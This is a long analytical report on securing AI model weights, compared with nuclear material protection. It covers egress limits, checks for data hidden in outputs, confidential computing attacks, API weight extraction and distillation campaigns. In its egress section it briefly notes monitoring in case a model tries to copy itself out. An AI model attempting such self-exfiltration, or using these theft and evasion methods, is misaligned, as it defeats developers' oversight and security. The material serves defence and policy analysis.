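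Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce B by checking outputs, in case an intruder has taken control of the server that writes the replies and is hiding stolen data in them. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same weights and seed should therefore make almost exactly the same choices, differing only because chips round numbers slightly differently. Replies that depart further from the expected text are suspect. The check takes less computing time than writing the reply did, because a model can process a finished text in parallel, typically at 3 to 10 times the speed.

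On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, which slows a thief more than 200-fold. In the 1 TB example, B falls from 1,000 GB a day to 5 GB, and T rises from one day to 200. The researchers tested models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, so applying the result to a frontier model is an extrapolation. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference would matter a lot to a company that checks millions of replies a day.

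Rinberg and colleagues also sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can react, as when 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the file at once. A limit on each server would do little against that, so the limit has to cover the whole site. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, long enough for a security team to notice and intervene. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. Limits and checks are meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate or slow ones.

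### Compression by the thief

The thief can shorten the theft by compressing the file. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens to recover accuracy. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Untrained weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 14-fold compression, the 200-day theft takes two weeks, and the one-day theft takes less than two hours.

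It is unclear how far this extends to frontier models. When the same researchers compressed a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits each, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. Even at 3 bits, roughly fivefold compression, it lost five points. But they repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so the poor result may reflect the short repair more than the size of the model.

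Other measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress. Within one family of models, the compressed weights of the larger ones stayed closer to the originals. A model with 70 billion weights showed very little numerical error even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee that a model still works. The largest model whose answers they tested after compression was about 1/250 the size of the one in their example theft.

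The threat looks somewhat smaller for two further reasons. First, developers often run models at 8 or even 4 bits per weight to save money, and a file already stored at 4 bits shrinks only another 3.5-fold to reach 1.15 bits. Second, a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of the long technical tasks for which someone might steal a frontier model, so a compressed copy could keep its exam score and still be much less useful. Even so, an owner would be careless to assume that c equals 1 when setting a limit, because fourfold compression is already ordinary practice and 14-fold has worked on at least one small model.

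Attempts to make weights harder to steal in this way have achieved little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, which raised the cost to the thief by 3 to 10%. They also tested an older proposal to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together. They easily undid the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

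### Compression by the owner

The owner can compress legitimate replies too, and so lower the limit on the cable without turning customers away. Redwood Research proposed placing a weaker model, whose loss the owner could tolerate, at both ends of the cable. The cable then needs to carry only the parts of the strong model's reply that the weaker model could not have predicted. Greenblatt thought that 100-fold compression was plausible.

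*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such methods can compress text. Standard compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size, and a language model can reduce text like Wikipedia to about a tenth. For chatbot conversations, the researchers halved the compressed size by adapting the model to each subject. For mathematics and programming problems, they asked the model to restate its answer briefly before compressing it, which reduced replies to between 3% and 4% of their original size. The customer then gets a different text, but usually cares more about a correct answer than the exact wording.

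Their most extreme method works like the game of twenty questions. The weaker model drafts an answer, then generates ten yes-or-no questions for the strong model, such as whether a certain step is correct. Both ends can generate the same questions independently, so only the ten answers cross the cable. These take up ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full reply. Among problems that the weaker model had got wrong and the strong one could solve, the method corrected 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

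The extra thinking accounts for some of the gain. When the weaker model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems. Customers paying for a frontier model would not accept a method that fails on most of the hard problems, and Rinberg and colleagues propose using ordinary compression whenever it fails.

The table shows what the more dependable methods would mean for a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of text a day. It assumes the thief can use everything the limit allows, except in the last row, where checking leaves 0.5% of the traffic usable.

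| Defence | Data the thief can take in a day | Time for the whole file | Time if the thief compresses it 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set at current traffic | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
| Text compressed to 10% | 100 GB | 10 days | 17 hours |
| Replies shortened, then compressed to 4% | 40 GB | 25 days | 1.8 days |
| Outputs checked, no compression | 5 GB | 200 days | 14 days |

The owner can't multiply these gains together, because checking restricts how much a reply can hide, and compressing the reply afterwards without changing its wording doesn't remove what is hidden. The limit is still worth having alongside the checks, since it would hold even if the intruder took over the server that does the checking.

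### Egress limits in practice

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with more than 100 other security measures. Its security systems can block transfers that use an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed, even with much of the system compromised. It also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn where its data was going.

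Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among its notable protections. The report says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that they prevent it. It gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data. Staff also watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of outgoing bandwidth, partly in case a model tries to copy itself out. Anthropic's protections as a whole aim to stop most non-state attackers. The report excludes from this aim states with novel attack methods and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

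The draft SL5 standard, meant to protect against attacks by the strongest states, requires much more. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, inside a wider network with no outside connection. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of each enclave to keep the weights inside "even if attempts go undetected". Each organisation would set its own limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition in June 2026 but kept the March draft's wording of this rule.

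The rule assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. That would be false for a public service that sends out the equivalent of its own weights every day, and the draft calls for other controls in such cases. But the draft mainly concerns a developer whose models do AI research inside the company. Such a developer can put data-intensive systems inside the enclave, strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, and let only results leave. If 5 GB of outgoing data a day were enough, a 3.6 TB file would take two years to steal, or about seven weeks after 14-fold compression.

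The transfer limit burdens developers who train a model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit has to be made on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make such training infeasible, though carrying updates between sites once a day might be a workaround.

### Why plutonium is no harder to carry

A model's file size is only a partial counterpart to the mass of fissile material, because a thief could carry a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a rucksack. Plutonium is so dense that 8 kg of the metal, the IAEA's significant quantity, takes up about 0.4 litres, slightly more than a can of soft drink. The equivalent amount of highly enriched uranium weighs less than 30 kg and would fill a large water bottle.

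A nuclear site cannot copy the egress limit either, because a door that lets a worker through will also let through a worker carrying 8 kg of plutonium. Spent fuel is harder to steal because a fuel assembly from a power reactor weighs hundreds of kilograms and, for decades after use, is too radioactive to approach safely without shielding. Reprocessing removes this protection by separating the plutonium from the radioactive waste.

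The size of model weights hinders theft only over a network. A portable drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket and weighs far less than the plutonium needed for a bomb. Brown and colleagues exclude insiders with USB drives from their analysis, and Greenblatt's 25% does not cover a thief who walks out with a drive. To prevent such theft, Greenblatt proposes a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five who watch one another and guards search everyone on the way out. These measures would be familiar to anyone who guards plutonium. The encrypted drives in the draft SL5 standard also need physical protection, but unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen drive would be useless without the key.

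File size doesn't protect against some kinds of loss. An intruder who can't remove the model may be able to run it on the owner's computers. Size also doesn't protect the know-how behind a model, which RAND notes can leak through a glimpse of a screen.

File size provides delay, which nuclear security also depends on. Any vault door will eventually give way to people with the right tools, so designers ask whether it will hold for longer than the guards need to arrive. They count only the time after an alarm goes off, because a thief whom nobody has noticed can keep working. An egress limit works in the same way, over days instead of minutes. If an alarm goes off during the transfer, staff can cut the connection, leaving the thief with only part of the model.

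Detecting a theft matters as much as limiting how fast data can leave. At the 0.1% daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues assume, 82% of thefts that take 200 days will succeed. To catch nine out of ten, the owner would need a daily chance of about 1.1%, or about 15% if the thief can compress the file 14-fold. A patient thief will try to keep the chance of detection low by taking a little at a time, as Smirnov did at Podolsk.

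## Protecting weights in constant use versus material in a vault

An egress limit controls how fast data leaves a data centre, but not who can read the weights inside it. Many people and programs may need that access, because a model's owner earns money from it only while it runs, and computers must read its weights to run it. The owner of plutonium, by contrast, can seal it in cans and lock them in a vault for years. A state that keeps plutonium for weapons gets most of what it wants, the power to deter an enemy, while the material stays in storage.

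### A working day for a set of weights

Suppose a developer trains a 3.6 TB model and starts selling access to it. The table follows the weights through an ordinary day on hardware without special protection. Accelerators are the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the model's arithmetic.

| Step | Who or what can read the weights | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the developer's servers | Anyone who can get both the file and its key | Yes |
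| Transfer to other data centres, often a cloud company's | The systems at each end that hold the key | Yes |
| Loading into the accelerators' memory | The server's operating system, its administrators, and anyone who can tamper with the machine | No |
| Serving customers | The same, plus the software that runs the model (customers only exchange text with it) | No |
| Internal research | Researchers and their software | No |

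Weights are easier to protect during storage and transfer. RAND advises developers to keep the encryption keys in a separate system, so that a stolen disk is useless by itself. Stray copies are a bigger problem. At SL2, RAND still allows for researchers copying the weights to other servers, where they may go untracked. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy.

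The server normally decrypts the weights when it loads the model, because chips can't compute on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that anyone with enough control over the machine can then read the weights, including the cloud company that owns it. The paper gives the usable memory of a B200, a recent NVIDIA GPU, as 183 GB, so the 3.6 TB model would need at least 20 of them. A popular service runs many such groups of chips day and night, and each group holds a complete, readable copy.

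Researchers need another kind of access because they train the model further, which changes the weights, and examine its internal workings for faults. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) gives its users the full weights.

### Fewer people and narrower interfaces

The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights. For SL3, RAND proposes letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own programs on them through a channel that restricts the output. Everyone else would use an interface limited to a few functions that the security team has checked. One function might accept text and return the model's reply. Two more would let a researcher train the model without reading its weights. The first would return the output of the model's final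 layer, and the second would take corrections to that output and pass them backwards through the network.

Such functions are easy to get wrong. If a function returns a single weight per request, someone could extract a model's weights by calling it a trillion times. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any measure of error the engineer chooses. RAND's example of an output quota, 1 GB a month per researcher, looks too generous, because fifty researchers who pooled their quotas could remove a 1 TB model in 20 months. However, the same passage also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights a year.

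A good interface stops an ordinary employee, or a hacker using that employee's account, from copying the weights. It does not stop an intruder who controls the machine it runs on, and it can let in unauthorised users. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary that puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group was able to use the model but did not steal its weights.

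Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impractical. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, partly eases this disagreement by saying that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct read access to the full frontier model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

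### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model is running. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the hardware. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the operating system never receives. Before sending the weights, the developer asks for an attestation, which is a report, signed by the chip, that identifies the software the TEE has loaded. If that software is the approved program, the developer sends the weights encrypted so that only the TEE can decrypt them. RAND's version also requires that the program be unable to output anything except the model's replies.

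Confidential computing should stop the cloud company's administrators, its other customers and an intruder in the operating system from reading the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks it fourth in importance among the measures considered and notes that it would let developers run secret models on machines they don't own.

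The protection is weaker inside the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the security design of an earlier NVIDIA chip, the H100, and explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works. The chip encrypts data travelling between it and the main processor, and access rules protect the data inside. An attacker who opened the package and probed the memory could bypass those rules. NVIDIA's design does not try to prevent this, although the attempt would probably destroy the chip. Gu and colleagues also found the system hard to assess because much of it is undocumented and closed. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted inside the GPU too, but they measured speed and assumed the security.

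A cheaper physical attack has succeeded against the main processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a device between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Current Intel and AMD servers always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to recover the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations. They could then forge attestations, and they ran unprotected programs on a machine that still passed NVIDIA's check. A thief who could do the same might persuade a developer to send its weights to an unprotected computer.

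Intel's older scheme for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel adopted the weaker encryption to raise that to 1 TB. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires new hardware. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products stop physical attacks of this kind, and they expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines. That is reasonable against a remote hacker, but less so against a technician who can open the machine. Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors, an older generation.

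Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly if engineers set it up well. Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured the slowdown on the H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on the newer B200.

| Hardware and task | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| H100, inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| One B200, inference with standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
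| One B200, inference with adapted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, inference with adapted software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures. They also tested only a single machine with eight GPUs, which together have less than 1.5 TB of memory. The 3.6 TB model would need at least three such machines, and they didn't measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. Engineers also lose some of their tools, because the GPU turns off detailed performance tracing to avoid leaking protected data.

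Confidential computing has advanced quickly since 2024, when RAND judged that it was not ready for production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as protecting a rack of 72 GPUs as a single unit, and advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal performance. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. But in July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still saw a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. For example, a proposed open standard from OPAQUE would tie weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

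### Secure weight modules

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a general-purpose computer, and it depends on dozens of other components. Gekker and colleagues propose replacing the TEE and those components with a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's computing. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which could be written only once, and a separate part would hold inputs and outputs. Fixed circuits would connect the two parts without ever letting weights pass into the second. If someone tried to open the case, the device would detect the attempt and erase its secrets.

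Banks and internet companies already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. A secure weight module would protect model weights in a similar way, but it would need something like a full GPU, while existing modules contain fairly simple circuits. It would stop an attacker who had taken over every other computer in the building, and should resist one who stole the device itself. Nobody has built one, so there is no record of how it fails. It would not prevent a customer from learning about the model through its replies, and its write-once memory would be awkward for researchers who want to change the weights.

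Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. They cite estimates from leading firms that resistance to tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar thinking to a whole data centre. It divides the centre into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. The design is meant to reach SL5.

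### What isolation costs

A state that only wants plutonium in reserve must pay for guards and concrete to lock it away, but the plutonium loses no value. Isolating a model can make it less valuable, and most of the loss may come from slowing down engineers rather than chips. At SL4, for instance, RAND wants at least a day to pass before engineers can change the code that handles the weights, so that colleagues have time to spot a malicious edit. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in the service, so customers would have to wait.

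RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about how much such rules would cost. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that no company could accept a security measure that slowed it down by 50%. The figure is illustrative, and Brundage thinks most measures would slow a company far less, though adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. In early 2025, when Brundage was writing, no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if it worked at half speed, and in two and a half years if it slowed by 10%. The larger slowdown would ruin a business, but a company might accept the smaller one, particularly if its rivals had to follow the same rules.

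Brundage's main argument for accepting the burden is that weights are a narrow target for protection. A company can't realistically stop every idea from leaking, but the weights are huge, they are stored in a few kinds of place, and almost nobody needs to read them directly. Not every model needs this protection, so developers could reserve it for their most capable models and leave the rest under ordinary security.

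Brundage gives two examples to show that a secret can be both secure and useful. The first is nuclear weapons, which their owners guard closely but also keep ready for use. This example is only partly comparable, because a warhead sits unused even when it is ready to fire, while a model answers customers all day. The second example, cryptographic keys, is closer, because billions of people rely on them to send email and buy things online. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe. However, the most valuable keys are kept offline most of the time, and less valuable ones are used for daily operations.

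Nevo contrasts model weights with cryptographic keys, which decades of trial and error have shown can be used 100 million times without being revealed. Nobody has comparable evidence for models, and Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect one to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. RAND's SL5 rules reflect this problem because they call for complete isolation from outside networks "except for production use", which is where most of the readable copies are. Keys show that heavy use and security are compatible in principle, but whether models can reach the same standard is still an open research question.

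### Nuclear material in use

Much fissile material is also handled outside vaults. At a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel, workers blend plutonium powder with uranium, press the mixture into pellets and load them into metal rods. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and pipes the plutonium from tank to tank. Research reactors, a number of them on university campuses, produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, and some still run on highly enriched uranium.

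Plants that process fissile material are harder to protect than a store of sealed cans. Smirnov could take uranium from the plant at Podolsk a little at a time because his job was to handle it. In a vault he would have had to break a seal or carry off a whole container. The problems at Tokai and Thorp also could not have happened to material in storage, because the missing plutonium at Tokai was mostly dust in the machinery and the leak at Thorp came from a pipe.

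Nuclear engineers also use narrow interfaces. Workers at a fuel plant handle plutonium in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the wall. The boxes are meant to keep workers from breathing the dust, but they also make it harder to steal powder. A narrow interface suits a factory, where the same steps repeat all day, and would also suit a service that only turns customers' text into replies.

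Material becomes hard to guard when people have to handle or change it, not simply because it is in constant use. American nuclear submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and in the newer classes the fuel stays sealed in the reactor for the life of the ship. The navy draws power from it every day, but nobody on board can get at it. A secure weight module would put a finished model in much the same position. Weights used in research are harder to protect because researchers have to handle or change them.

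A research reactor site is a fairer comparison for today's AI developers than either a vault or a fuel plant. Plutonium leaves fuel and reprocessing plants as their product, so a thief can take amounts small enough to pass as measurement error. At a research reactor, as in an AI data centre, the valuable material stays where it is while outsiders send in work and take away results. Some sites also have a critical assembly, a very low-power reactor in which physicists test new designs by rearranging the fuel by hand. One is at Obninsk, the town whose institute was the likely source of the uranium seized in Landshut and Prague. The assembly has used tens of thousands of small discs of uranium and plutonium, which are easy to pocket and, because the reactor runs at such low power, not radioactive enough to deter a thief. Staff need to handle the discs, and AI researchers want the full weights,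 because they don't know in advance what the next experiment will require.

Governments have converted many research reactors from highly enriched uranium to uranium enriched to just under 20%, which works for most of the same purposes and is far less useful for a bomb. An AI developer can similarly run experiments on a smaller, less dangerous model whenever the results are likely to carry over. But some questions can be answered only on the frontier model itself, just as a few high-performance reactors still use highly enriched uranium because their operators have no adequate substitute.

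## Capability that leaks through a model's outputs

A developer can let outsiders use a model without releasing its weights, just as a research reactor can serve outside users without giving up its fuel. But the model's answers reflect the skills that make it valuable, and a rival who collects enough answers can train another model to give similar ones, a process called distillation. Encrypted chips and locked server rooms don't prevent this, because the rival never needs the weights.

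### Teacher and student

Suppose a company wants its mediocre model, the student, to write better software. It chooses a stronger model as the teacher, sends it a large set of programming problems through customer accounts, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad replies, which is easy with software because the company can run each program to see whether it works, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

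This training works like that of any other language model. If the teacher answered a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the student's error on that answer is

error = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's next token. A token that the student considered 20% likely adds 1.6 to the error, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.1. Training shifts the student's weights to reduce the total. The same arithmetic would work on any web page, but few web pages contain a correct solution to exactly the problem the student finds hard.

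Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A student model learns more from answers that include this reasoning, because it can practise the intermediate steps. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists three other uses of a teacher model: inventing new exercises, cleaning up training data, and grading the student's attempts. A grade may be a single number, so even a very tight limit on outgoing data would let it through.

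The student keeps its own architecture and can be much smaller than the teacher. It learns the skills that the questions called for, but not abilities that nobody asked about or that the teacher refused to show. It may not learn the teacher's refusals either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

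Distillation is usually legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some sell customers the tools to do the same. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use, often through false accounts.

### Recovering the weights themselves

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but in 2024 researchers also recovered some actual weights through a public interface. The method, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, exploits the last layer of the network. That layer takes a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*, to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

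*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand, so no more than *d* lists of scores can be independent of one another, however many someone collects. Counting the independent lists gives *d*, and standard linear algebra then gives *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The interfaces displayed only some of the scores, but they let customers adjust individual scores and see the effect, which was enough to reconstruct the rest.

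The researchers recovered the last layer of two small, older OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension, *d*, of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method can't recover the earlier layers, because they are not simple multiplications. In a model with 1.8 trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a *d* of 10,000, the last layer would hold less than 0.1% of the weights, far too few to run the model. Companies have since worried much more about distillation.

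### The accusations of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 12, 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It had seen similar attempts from private companies and researchers around the world.

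In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for distillation and had disguised where their requests came from, according to a Reuters report quoted in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures on February 23. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

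| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It describes this evidence but does not publish data that outsiders could check.

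On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memorandum to government departments that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum included promises to share information with American companies and to explore ways of holding foreign ones accountable, but it imposed no penalties.

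In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between April and June, Tom's Hardware reports. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 13 a day if they were spread evenly over three months. A busy programmer could send that many, so no single account would have to look suspicious.

The next dispute was about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes the accusation as technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that, given the timing, "Fable 5 likely had no impact as a distillation teacher".

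On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' AI development and repeat the allegation that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train K3.

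Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The listed models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so those two models could have contributed only to later versions. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These oddities are a reason not to rely on every item in the lists, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

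Three weeks later OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as reported by Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### China's replies

The Chinese government rejects the accusations and defends distillation. In July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked any actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on them, and that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Foreign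 ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The argument about timing has some force for Fable 5. It is weaker as a general defence, because a company can add distilled data late in training and, if Anthropic is right, MiniMax switched to a new teacher model within a day. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss, since American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. But many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can distil one without opening false accounts.

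### How much leaks

Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported by Anthropic contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 TB of text. The service in Brown and colleagues' example, with 100 million daily users, would send out more than that in a day. An egress limit has to let such exchanges through because a meter on the cable can't distinguish them from ordinary customer traffic.

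CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the data DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, which trained the model to imitate good answers. The research group Epoch AI put that data at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. If every exchange had the same number of tokens, its share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's data for that stage, and MiniMax's would be at least 120 billion, far more than R1's data. The extraction figures leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect.

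Volume does not measure how much a student model improves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, says that distillation can transfer capabilities to a smaller model "with minimal performance loss". Kratsios wrote, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models from unauthorised campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

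DeepSeek's January 2025 technical report on R1 compares two ways of training a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. It trained another without a teacher model, by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
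| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same starting model, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the model without a teacher and R1 in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science. The student had about a twentieth of R1's weights. The gains were large, but the student still fell short of R1 on every test, so both descriptions of distillation are partly right. However, DeepSeek could give its student R1's complete reasoning, while a competitor often can't get the complete reasoning of an American model. Exam scores may also exaggerate how well the student would do on long practical tasks.

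Nobody outside the accused companies can run the same comparison for their main models. CNAS says this would require training the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers care more about them.

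CNAS still infers that distillation works, because otherwise these firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error". The low price of the data weakens that argument. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at no more than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, 400 billion tokens cost $2 million. Anthropic's prices may be several times higher, but even a fairly small improvement could justify the purchase for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

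The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to all six firms. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions against the Chinese developers but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one of them. That conclusion is safer, because the evidence that several companies collected outputs from American models on a large scale is fairly strong, but how much of their progress came from doing so is unknown.

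### Defences and what they cost honest users

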